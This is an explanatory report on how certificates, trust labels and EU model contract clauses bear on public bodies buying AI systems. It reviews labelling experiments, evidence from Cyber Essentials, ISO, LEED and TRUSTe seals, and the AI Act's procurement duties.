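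Every system had two scores. One was its accuracy, and the other was the quality of its data, which stood for how well it would cope with new cases. The researchers varied two things:

- The share of bad systems in the pool was low, medium or high.
- Participants saw either no scores or the accuracy score alone.

That makes six groups. A seventh group faced the high share of bad systems but saw both scores, as a benchmark for full disclosure.

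Without any scores, people reacted to the share of bad systems, but not strongly enough. They used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when many were bad. They learned only a little over the rounds.

Seeing the accuracy score helped participants avoid bad systems. When the share of bad systems was low or medium, their results improved by enough to offset a doubling of that share. The benefit shrank when bad systems were common, partly because participants became worse at using the score. Disclosure improved their choice of system when they delegated, but it did not make them delegate more often.

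With both scores, people avoided the bad systems, and the systems they could pick were right 90% of the time. Yet they delegated only about 58% of their decisions and earned around 20% less than if they had always delegated. They may have disliked the risk or preferred to decide for themselves.

A single accuracy figure helped a lot in the experiment, which is encouraging for public buyers, but more than half of the completed FactSheets lacked one. Accuracy figures disclosed in practice would probably help less, because those in the experiment were true and comparable across all ten systems. A town also buys a chatbot once and keeps it for years, so it can't learn from its mistakes over ten rounds as participants could.

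### More trust and better-placed trust

People in the market experiment made better choices but did not use AI more. Most label experiments instead measure whether trust goes up. Scharowski's dissertation, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, sets the goal as trust and distrust that match how trustworthy a system actually is.

A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Suppose two chatbots answer questions about housing benefit, one well and one badly, and 60 out of 100 people rely on whichever one they get. A useful measure is

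D = G − B

where G is the share of people who rely on the good chatbot and B is the share who rely on the bad one. Here D = 60 − 60 = 0.

If both suppliers get the same certificate and reliance on each chatbot rises to 70, trust has gone up but D is still zero, and ten more people in every hundred now act on the bad chatbot's answers. If only the good supplier gets the certificate, and reliance on its chatbot rises to 70 while reliance on the other falls to 55, D rises to 15. A survey would find higher trust in the certified chatbots in both cases.

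A certificate has to separate good products from bad ones. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 may not do this, because the standard sets no minimum accuracy. Labels can even go disproportionately to untrustworthy companies, as Benjamin Edelman found with privacy seals on websites.

Labels with several levels might work better than a plain seal. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with a green, yellow or red light for trustworthiness, or with no light. Trust was highest with green and lowest with red. Products without a light got about the same ratings as those with yellow, so people did not treat a missing light as a sign of low trustworthiness.

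A red light is more informative than a missing certificate, because a company without a certificate may have failed the audit or may never have applied. Pfeuffer assigned the lights at random, so the experiment shows that people follow them but doesn't test whether a real inspector would award them correctly. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly distinguished more sharply between green and red, so those who most need help choosing may get less from the label.

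Very few experiments vary both the certificate and the quality of the system. In one that did, 644 people identified bacterial infestations with the help of an AI, according to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of the research. Before using the system, those given a certified one trusted it more than those given an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, its reliability mattered much more than the certificate. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified.

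According to the same summary, people with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it had a certificate. Well-placed trust also requires rejecting its wrong advice. The drop in vigilance matters most for tools such as AI note-takers. If a certificate makes doctors check the notes less carefully, more errors could get into patients' records even though the software is unchanged.

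Some of the Swiss interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust", and one wanted to know whether a system was right 99% of the time or 80%. In the survey, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. People can also assume that a seal covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor in which shoppers took a seal for online shops as a sign of better products, although it covered business and security practices.

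### Consumers, officials and residents

The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public responding as consumers or job applicants. None of the experiments had procurement officers evaluate competing bids. Much of the research comes from marketing. *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (2024), which describes its experiments as the first on consumer approval of AI certificates, appeared in a marketing journal, as did *Beyond Black Boxes*.

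The closest evidence on how public buyers respond to such labels comes from interviews. Fischer and colleagues showed labels modelled on the EU's energy labels to 16 people with an interest in AI, two of whom worked for public service providers. The interviewees liked how quickly they could read the labels, and one compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine. They disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves. However, they were commenting on labels for image-recognition models and did not have to run a tender or justify a budget.

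A certification label might influence a procurement officer less than it would a consumer, because the officer has weeks to read the bids and can ask for test results. But the officer also has to justify the choice if something goes wrong, and a certificate helps with that whether or not the product is any good. It is unclear which of these matters more.

Officials without AI training may react to certification much as lay people do. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, another vendor's summary, describes interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. The lay users viewed certification more favorably than the experts did and preferred yearly checks, while the experts wanted checks tied to updates. The experts' preference makes more sense for chatbots, which can change between yearly audits.

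Residents usually have no say in which system the council buys, so asking whether they would use it is much less useful than asking the same about a music app. When a housing office has already put a chatbot on its website and cut its telephone hours, the important questions are whether residents check its answers with staff before acting on them, and whether a certificate on the page makes them less likely to check.

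## The measured effects of older certificates

AI certificates are too new for anyone to have measured their long-run effects, but companies have held other kinds for decades. Researchers have compared certified and uncertified organisations on insurance claims, sales, injuries and spam. It is hard to tell whether a certificate changed the firms that got it or just attracted firms that were already different.

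### Cyber Essentials

Britain launched Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic computer security, in June 2014. The scheme is meant to stop common attacks that need little skill, not a determined attacker who has targeted one company. A procurement notice that year made the certificate compulsory for suppliers on some central government contracts, notably those that involve personal information or certain IT products. The fullest official account is the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which Pye Tait Consulting carried out for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

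A certified organisation has to have five controls:

- Firewalls expose only necessary services to the internet.
- Secure configuration limits computers and network devices to the functions they need.
- User access control gives accounts only to authorised people, with no more access than their work requires.
- Malware protection stops known malicious software and untrusted programs from running.
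- Security update management fixes known flaws when a fix is available.

The designers of Cyber Essentials consulted widely and received many suggestions for further controls. They kept to five because each addition would have made the certificate harder and more expensive to get, according to the *Cyber Essentials brochure* from the National Cyber Security Centre, which owns the scheme.

The certificate has two levels. For the basic one, a firm fills in an online questionnaire, gets a board member to sign it off and sends supporting documents to a certification body for review. This is between self-certification and an audit, because the body reads the answers but doesn't test the firm's computers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Certificates at both levels last a year.

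The newest figures come from *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), a reworking of official data by CyberSmart, a company that sells help with the certificate. Certification bodies issued 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, almost 20% more than a year earlier, and 15,185 of them were followed by a Plus certificate. The government's total of 61,430 counts those twice. CyberSmart estimates that about 52% of large private employers hold a certificate, compared with 24% of medium-sized firms, 7.4% of small ones and 1.4% of those with fewer than ten staff. The true shares are probably a little lower, since one organisation can hold several certificates.

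Government contracts seem to have led many firms to certify for the first time. In DSIT's survey, 35% of users named them as the main reason they first certified. In the application records for the year to June 2026, a government contract was the reason given in only about 11% of cases, while giving customers confidence was the reason in 40%. The 35% and 11% figures are compatible because most applications are now renewals, while the survey asked about the first certification. Some of the firms that want to reassure customers may also be responding to pressure that isn't written into a contract.

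### What the government's evaluation measured

The evaluators surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Among the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 48% saved time when checking certified suppliers.

Organisations without certificates were about as confident in their own security as those with them. DSIT plausibly attributes this to overconfidence, but certificate holders can be overconfident too. The evaluators didn't try to count successful attacks, because attacks may be infrequent and firms may hide them. They compared firms with and without certificates because this was quicker than surveying firms before certification and again a year later. They weighted the comparison group by size and nation but didn't match the firms in any more detail. When they asked holders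 whether using the scheme to manage suppliers had reduced incidents, 8% had noticed a reduction and 57% found it too difficult to tell.

Holders were also more worried about an attack, at 5.8 out of 10 against 3.7 for non-holders. DSIT interprets this as greater awareness, but it could equally mean that worried firms are more likely to apply.

The evidence that the controls themselves work is better. DSIT describes a 2015 study in which Such and colleagues examined 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. The five controls dealt with 99% of them, compared with none when the controls were absent. In 2019 the same lead author examined 137 vulnerabilities that affected at least one of 20 small and medium-sized firms. The controls dealt fully with 69% and partly with another 29%.

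These studies tested the controls, not the certificate. A firm can install all five controls without seeking a certificate, and a firm with a basic certificate can implement them badly. Certificate holders told the evaluators that they would very probably have adopted the controls anyway. If they were right, the certificate adds little, even though the controls work very well.

The survey also included 53 organisations that had a certificate for ISO 27001, the management-system standard for information security, but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% met only some of the five controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but the result is a warning against treating a management-system certificate as proof that the basics are in place. ISO/IEC 42001 is also a management-system standard.

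### Insurance claims and selection bias

The most quoted evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. Certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy, according to an NCSC review cited by DSIT. By October 2024 the figure was 92%. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

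Insurance claims are a better measure than confidence, because a firm usually makes a claim only after something has gone wrong. But the comparison suffers from selection bias, meaning that the groups already differed for reasons unrelated to the certificate.

Suppose 1,000 firms are insured, half of them careful and half careless. Each year, 2% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless ones make a claim. The certificate doesn't affect any firm's security, but 80% of the careful firms get it and only 10% of the careless ones do.

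| Group | Careful firms | Careless firms | Claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 400 | 50 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 13 / 450 = 2.9% |
| Uncertified | 100 | 450 | 2 + 45 = 47 | 47 / 550 = 8.5% |

Certified firms have a 66% lower claim rate than uncertified firms, even though the certificate has no effect. If all the careful firms and none of the careless ones were certified, the difference would be 80%.

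Selection can produce only a limited difference, though. If the certificate had no effect, the gap in claim rates between certified and uncertified firms could be no larger than the gap between careful and careless ones. To produce a 92% difference, careless firms would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones (1 / 0.08). That is a big gap, so the certificate probably accounts for part of the 92%. It is hard to say how much, because firms also differ in size, trade and the amount of data they hold.

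How firms got their insurance may add to the difference. Cyber Essentials comes with cyber cover at no extra cost. If the certified group includes firms that got their policy this way, some may have forgotten about it when they needed to claim. Firms that bought the same policy separately may have had a reason to expect trouble.

How much selection matters depends on what the buyer wants. A town choosing between two suppliers can benefit from a certificate that careful firms tend to hold, even if getting it changed nothing. If the town makes the certificate compulsory, careless firms have to get it too, and once every firm has it, it no longer helps anyone pick a careful supplier. A compulsory certificate reduces incidents only if it makes careless firms change what they do. Otherwise, the 1,000 firms in the example would still make 60 claims a year after all of them certified.

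A large British wealth manager asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and security incidents fell by around 80% afterwards, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs*. Because the request went to the whole network, the result doesn't depend on careful firms volunteering. But the company may also have improved its security in other ways, or the earlier period may have been unusually bad. Asking half the network a year before the other half would have given it a comparison group.

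The government could learn more from existing records. Applicants state why they want the certificate, so an insurer could look separately at firms that certified because a contract required it. Those firms had less choice about certifying than the others. They would still differ from firms that never bid for such contracts, but the comparison would be fairer than the one that produced the 92% figure.

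### Matched studies of ISO certificates

To reduce selection bias, Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, used matching. Among nearly 1,000 companies in California, they compared those that adopted ISO 9001, the management-system standard for quality, with similar companies that didn't. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and sales, jobs and average pay grew faster at those that survived. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not.

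Matching removes only the differences recorded in the data. Two firms can look identical in those records even though one has an ambitious owner who is about to seek bigger customers and wants a certificate to show them. That firm would probably have grown faster than the other even without ISO 9001.

*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the US* (2005) looked at American firms' finances after they were first certified. Three years later, certified firms were doing significantly better than every comparison group the researchers tried, but the size and timing of the improvement depended on the group.

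Public buyers would benefit somewhat from these effects, since a supplier that stays in business can keep supporting its product. The results are less encouraging on safety. The change in injuries was small, and the clearest gains were commercial, as one would expect if the certificate mainly helped firms win customers.

ISO 14001, the environmental management-system standard, sets no emissions limit, much as ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy. Certifying a process could still improve results if the standard's good reputation gives companies a reason to take costly steps they would not take on their own.

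Such an effect should be easier to detect for pollution than for AI. Factories must meet legal requirements on what they emit, and regulators record whether they comply. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate often has no comparable external requirement for its chatbot's answers.

### Green buildings in California

A public body's purchasing rule can also affect people who never sell to it. Some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a standard from the nonprofit US Green Building Council. LEED awards points for things as cheap as bike racks and as expensive as cleaning up polluted land. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examines whether private builders also adopted the standard, although the rules didn't apply to them.

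Cities that adopt such a rule tend to be richer and greener, so a simple comparison would suffer from selection bias. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched 26 of these cities with 180 others that had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Prius hybrids, a measure of green tastes. The matched groups also turned out to be similar in income, education and number of solar installations.

Private builders registered about 2.1 more buildings a year for LEED in cities with a rule than in the matched cities, an increase of roughly 30%. (Registration declares an intention to certify, and certification comes after construction.) Registrations also rose by about 12% in cities that bordered one with a rule. These neighbouring cities hadn't chosen the policy, so their own enthusiasm for it can't explain the increase there.

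In a stricter test that followed each city before and after its rule, the effect in the cities with rules was still positive but not statistically significant, while the effect on neighbouring cities remained significant. Architects and other building professionals in those neighbouring cities had begun to earn LEED qualifications faster before the rules took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public discussion of the coming rules may explain this.

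The researchers think the rules broke a deadlock. Developers didn't want to plan green buildings until local architects and contractors knew the standard, and the architects and contractors didn't want to study it until someone was building. When a city guaranteed a programme of LEED buildings, both groups had a reason to start. The effect was no larger in cities where people cared more about the environment, which suggests the rules didn't work mainly as publicity.

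Simcoe and Toffel measured the spread of LEED certification, not its effect on the environment. Engineering studies have linked LEED to lower energy use, but some observers doubt that all certified buildings save energy. A purchasing rule would have spread a poor standard in the same way. Simcoe and Toffel warn that governments could lock a market into whichever standard they choose, which is most dangerous when companies wrote the standard to head off stricter regulation.

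### Privacy seals that attracted bad websites

TRUSTe was the best-known seal for website privacy in the early 2000s, and Microsoft and eBay displayed it. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) found that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

Edelman's data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically entered a fresh email address in each website's forms and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on isolated computers and scanned them for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for popularity and type of site. It was smaller, but still present, among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

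A seal is good news about a site only if

P(seal | good site) > P(seal | bad site)

A seal is a reason to trust a site only if good sites are more likely than bad ones to have it. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of good sites and 0.38% of bad sites had the TRUSTe seal, so a visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

This is adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the keenest to take part. It can happen even if the certifier doesn't intend to help them. For example, a seal might cost £5,000. A well-known honest firm would gain only £3,000 in extra sales from it, because customers already trust the firm, while a dubious firm would gain £12,000. If the certifier barely checks, only the dubious firm has reason to buy the seal. If the certifier requires the dubious firm to spend £20,000 fixing its product first, that firm stays away, and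 the seal starts to be evidence that a firm is trustworthy.

Certifiers have little short-term reason to insist on strict standards. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that an issuer gets a fee for each certificate and nothing for turning an applicant away. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on sites' self-assessments. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a site to change anything.

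Customers ought to stop believing a seal like this, but they may learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were reputable, and none of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests. Of the 1,554 sites on its list in January 2006, 3.4% failed. Edelman had to assume that sites that behaved badly later had also behaved badly earlier. Still, the pattern fits a certifier whose first members earned it a good reputation, which later members exploited and damaged.

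TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true even if its members were still worse than average. A fairer objection is that the seal covered privacy policies, whereas SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict in the same way. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users care about spam and spyware. Whether or not the objection holds, visitors who took the seal as a general sign of safety were misled.

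BBBOnLine, a stricter seal, did better. It required membership of a local Better Business Bureau, an American business association, and a satisfactory record on complaints. Only three of its 287 sites in the data failed, or about 1%. That is too few to show that the seal was informative, and among the more complex sites the estimate linked the seal to more failures, though this could have been chance. Strict checking was also slow, and BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications. It issued only 631 privacy certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

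### Which findings carry over to AI

Edelman's result probably carries over best, because AI certificates share the conditions it depends on: the applicant pays the certifier, the buyer can't easily see the quality of the product, and a weak supplier has more to gain from a certificate than a famous supplier does. Accreditation is the main defence, since an accreditor can withdraw its approval from a certifier that passes everyone. A buyer that demands a certificate without requiring the certifier to be accredited gives suppliers a reason to look for the most lenient one.

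The LEED findings apply in part to AI. AI standards are still new and auditors with AI skills are scarce, so a promise of public contracts could persuade suppliers and auditors to invest at the same time. But government was a very large customer for construction, and landlords could charge higher rents for green buildings. Simcoe and Toffel caution against applying their results where the government buys a small share and adopters get few direct benefits. Local government rules might therefore lead more makers of municipal chatbots to adopt a certificate but hardly affect the companies that supply the underlying models.

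Cyber Essentials is harder to copy for AI. Its designers could start from known types of attack and choose a few controls that stop most of them in almost any organisation. Nobody has found a comparable set of controls for a chatbot's wrong answers, which depend on the question, the language and the local rules. Certificates for narrower problems look more promising. They could cover whether a supplier keeps residents' questions out of its training data, or whether a transcription tool deletes recordings on time, because an assessor can verify both in much the same way for every product.

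Researchers could study the older certificates because organisations outside the certified firms recorded the results. Insurers recorded claims, for example, and SiteAdvisor recorded spam. Comparable records for AI are scarce. If an AI system gives a wrong answer about housing benefit, the error may never be recorded, and councils that do log such errors may define them differently from one another.

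A certificate also becomes less informative when an AI product changes after the audit. Installing updates promptly is one of the five Cyber Essentials controls, because an update normally closes a security hole. But an update to a chatbot's LLM can improve its answers about parking and worsen its answers about council tax, so the buyer has to test the chatbot again to find out whether it still works.

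## The European Union's model contract clauses for AI

The European Union's model clauses for AI are contract terms that a public body can attach as a schedule to its agreement with a supplier. They give the public body strong rights to information, to audits and to its own data, but they leave the required accuracy of the system blank. A buyer that doesn't fill it in can still inspect the system as the contract allows, but has no agreed level of accuracy to hold it to.

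### From Amsterdam to Brussels

The City of Amsterdam wrote standard terms for buying algorithms before the EU took up the idea. Its terms separately require the supplier to explain how it built the system and with what data, to help the city explain individual decisions to residents, and to open the technical workings, such as source code, to auditors if necessary. Separating these requirements made the terms easier for suppliers to accept, because they could be open about their choices without publishing their code.

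The EU's clauses grew out of these terms. A first version appeared in April 2023. Organisers then held two roundtables with the European Commission's industry department and a group of large public buyers, according to *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses*, a page from Living-in.EU, a network of European cities and regions. *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, by Naves (2023) of the Dutch law firm Pels Rijcken, presented the September version as a draft for discussion and not an official EU document.

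At that point the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, the law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. After the EU adopted the Act in June 2024, the drafters updated the clauses to match the final text, and the new version came out on 5 March 2025. The updated clauses are non-binding (Inside Privacy, *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*). They consist of a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI and a commentary (European Commission, *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*).

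The AI Act determines which systems are high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications, and some systems that control access to public services. A system that helps decide who gets a housing allowance could be high-risk, but a chatbot that explains parking permits normally would not be. Most of the chatbots, transcription tools and translation tools that towns buy therefore fall under the light form of the clauses.

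The light form covers transparency, risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*. Sanchez-Graells points out in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the 2023 light form had no default terms on quality management, corrective actions or audits, so a buyer who started from it might never learn that such terms existed. He considers the 2025 update minor. A town using the light form should check whether it has an audit clause and, if it doesn't, copy the one in the high-risk form. The high-risk form is available for any purchase, and its first annex allows for algorithms that don't legally count as AI.

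### What the high-risk form requires

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) has 21 articles and eight annexes. The Commission calls it a working document and makes the buyer fully responsible for its use.

| Subject | Supplier's main duties | Left to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; test before delivery | Request a test in its own environment |
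| Data | Use relevant, representative data; look for bias | List the datasets and each side's rights |
| Documentation | Hand over technical documents and instructions at delivery; update them after major changes | Read them, or pay someone to |
| Logs | Build in automatic records of events; keep those under its control | Choose whether to require real-time access |
| Transparency | Make the output possible to interpret | Describe the measures |
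| Human oversight | Let staff override or stop the system | Describe extra measures, if it wants any |
| Accuracy and security | Reach an "appropriate level" | Set the level and the security measures |
| Audit | Cooperate with one audit a year, or one after a major change | Order the audit and pay the auditor |
| Data rights | Use the buyer's data only for this contract | Decide on any exceptions |

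The clause on risk management requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The supplier has to choose these before it sees the results, so it can't pick ones afterwards that make the system look good. But the supplier also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a city buys a system to rank applicants for social housing, the applicants bear that risk and the city is accountable to them, so the city should probably add a requirement that it agree to the supplier's judgement.

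The technical documentation covers much more than the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet. It includes dated and signed test reports, the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, and a description of any model the supplier took from another company, with the licence terms. A supplier that wrote only "high accuracy" in this documentation, as one might on a FactSheet, would be in breach of contract.

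The clause on data is harder to apply to products built on an LLM because, according to a drafting note, it assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data used to develop the system. A small firm that builds on another company's model would have to vouch for data it had never seen. The form also has no flow-down clause to bind the company that made the underlying model. A buyer of a chatbot could limit the clause to the data the supplier added and run its own tests to cover the rest.

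The form applies to the original system and new versions of it, and the supplier has to keep the system compliant until the contract ends. An unplanned change that affects compliance, or alters what the system is for, counts as a "Substantial Modification" and gives the buyer a right to another audit. However, a supplier could list regular LLM updates as planned changes in its first assessment, which would exclude them from the definition. A buyer that wants a new test after every model update has to add that requirement to the contract.

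The clauses also define "delivery" unusually, as the moment when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions and is ready. They include no acceptance test, because the Commission left acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract. A town that attaches the clauses to a standard purchase order could end up paying based only on the supplier's own statement.

### When a supplier breaks a clause

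Suppose a city buys a system that reads applications for emergency housing and flags the urgent ones for staff. In the contract's annex on accuracy, the city requires the system to flag at least 97% of the applications that its caseworkers consider urgent. The supplier hands over test reports showing that it does. Six months later, the caseworkers check 400 urgent applications and find that the system flagged only 364, or 91%, missing 36 applications when the contract allowed for 12.

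Under the clause on corrective actions, the supplier must immediately bring the system back into compliance and inform the city. If the supplier disputes the figures, the city can order an audit, and the supplier must let the auditors interview its staff, visit its premises and examine how it manages risk. The city then issues a report with a reasonable deadline for repairs. A supplier that misses the deadline is in default "by operation of law", so the city shouldn't have to send another formal warning first. The city may also publish the report's conclusions, which could worry a supplier with other public customers more than the default.

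The city pays any outside auditor and pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time, but the supplier loses that fee if the audit finds that it broke the clauses. This is a fair way to discourage pointless audits, though a small town has to find the money for an auditor before it can prove a breach.

The model clauses set no penalty and don't mention termination, so what the city can do about the default depends on the main contract and national law. The audit article's clumsy wording also ties the duty to repair defects to a breach of "this article". A supplier's lawyer could argue that the duty doesn't apply to poor accuracy, because that breaches a different article. The city can avoid this argument by changing "this article" to "these clauses".

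If the city had left the accuracy annex blank, the supplier would have promised only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and could argue that 91% is appropriate for a tool that assists human caseworkers. The city could still ask which threshold the supplier had set for its own tests, but the supplier might have chosen 90%.

The clauses on data don't require any numbers. The housing applications belong to the city, and the supplier may not use them for other purposes, such as improving a product it sells elsewhere. On request, the supplier must return the applications or destroy them and provide evidence of the destruction. If it has already trained a model on them in breach of the contract, deleting the files won't undo the training, so the main contract needs a remedy for that case.

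It also needs to fix a problem in the indemnities, the promises to cover the other side's costs if someone else makes a claim. The supplier covers privacy and intellectual property claims that result from the city's use of the system, and the city covers claims that result from the use of its data. Read literally, the city's promise covers even uses that the contract forbids. If the supplier misused the applications and an applicant sued it, the supplier could try to make the city pay. A court might well refuse, but one added line would limit the indemnity to permitted uses.

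An optional clause requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions. A family whose application the system failed to flag could learn what role the system played in the decision, and the city could pass on the technical information needed to check. The strongest version of the clause also covers the source code and the datasets. No court established such details in the Wisconsin sentencing case.

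### Duties of suppliers and public buyers under the AI Act

The AI Act puts most duties for high-risk systems on the "provider", usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The provider has to manage risks, use suitable data, keep documentation and achieve appropriate accuracy. The high-risk form of the model clauses repeats most of these duties, so a city can enforce them through its contract as soon as it finds a fault, without waiting for a regulator, which enforces the Act on its own timetable.

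The form also requires the supplier to carry out a conformity assessment, in which the supplier checks its own quality management and documents against the clauses. A buyer that wants an outside opinion has to use its right to an audit.

A public body that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer" with its own duties. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* (Karathanasis, 2025) explains that a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and needs assurance that the system meets the Act's requirements. Before using certain systems, it must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment, which identifies who might be harmed and what the public body will do if that happens.

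Karathanasis argues that this assessment should influence the tender from the beginning. A city buying facial recognition, for example, could use it to set accuracy requirements for different demographic groups, give more points to bidders that have dealt with the risks, and require the supplier to help keep the assessment up to date. This timing seems right, because a city that assesses the risks after signing the contract may find that it needs a feature the contract doesn't require.

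The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions in which a high-risk system played a part. The public body has to provide the explanation, often about software it doesn't understand. In the model form, the supplier's duties to help with explanations and with the fundamental-rights assessment are optional. A city buying a high-risk system should include both, because without them it still has its legal duties but no contractual right to the supplier's help.

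The rules on logs have a similar gap. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Under the form, the supplier keeps the logs it controls and hands them over when the contract ends, unless the buyer opts for real-time access. A city without real-time access can still demand information to check compliance, but it would have to know of a reason to ask.

### Later deadlines and missing standards

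The Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the changes affect the organisations that use AI as well as its developers.

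The delay does not cover Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT points out. Among other things, this article requires chatbots to let people know they are dealing with AI. For a town whose only AI is a website chatbot, this matters more than the high-risk rules.

The contract clauses are more useful while the legal duties are postponed. A city that signs a contract with the high-risk form in January 2027 binds its supplier about eleven months before the law does. The supplier may say it is not ready or ask for more money, and the city can no longer reply that the law requires the same things anyway. If the contract runs until 2030, the city can reasonably insist on the clauses, because the legal duties will apply for most of its term.

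One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requests to support an EU law. After the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators have to prove that its system breaks the law, rather than the company having to prove that it complies. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, as the Commission specified in its request for the AI standards.

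The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible, missed a deadline in April 2025 and another in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2025 they adopted an emergency shortcut that lets them skip the final vote if a draft gets a positive response in the public enquiry, and save the comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Companies and buyers get a standard sooner, but it may have known faults.

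The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament's timeline, last updated a week later, lists all the others as still in development.

EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers, as BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains. ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar topics, but it is not a harmonised standard. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office found in 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard focused on legal compliance.

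Unfortunately for buyers, the only standard available so far concerns how a supplier organises its work, and those that could help a city fill in the annexes on accuracy, transparency and oversight are not yet available. When they do arrive, they will not replace the contract. A presumption of conformity helps a supplier with the regulator, but the supplier is still in breach if the contract requires the system to flag 97% of urgent applications and it flags 91%.

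Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the EU's AI standards are developed. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If suppliers dominate the committees that write the standards, a city that copies a standard into its contract may be adopting terms that suppliers wrote for themselves.

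### Asking for certificates under EU procurement law

For contracts above certain values, the EU's 2014 procurement directive limits which certificates a public buyer can demand. The buyer's conditions must be linked to the contract and proportionate to it. The buyer must also accept equivalent certificates.

Conditions must be linked to the contract, so a public buyer cannot impose conditions on a company's general policies. A city buying a translation service can ask how the supplier tests translations, but not whether the supplier has an ethics policy for the AI it uses in its own recruitment. The same rule gives the city a legal reason to insist that a certificate cover the service it is buying.

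Whether a requirement is proportionate depends on the size and risk of the purchase. Requiring EN 18286 may be reasonable for a system that helps decide on benefits, since the supplier will need a quality management system by December 2027 anyway. It would be hard to justify for a chatbot that answers questions about library opening hours.

The rule on equivalents applies to standards in the specification as well as to certificates. A city that names a standard must add "or equivalent" and consider other proof that a bidder offers. Sanchez-Graells concludes in *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* that buyers therefore can't count on making certification a condition of bidding. He wrote before the AI Act was final, and about the digital tools that purchasing offices use themselves, but the rule is general.

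His conclusion is a little too pessimistic for a well-equipped buyer, because the bidder has to show that its evidence is equivalent and the buyer can reject a vague claim. A town without specialists has a harder task. It may have asked for a certificate because it couldn't assess a supplier's processes, and now it has to judge whether a 60-page report from an unfamiliar consultancy proves the same thing.

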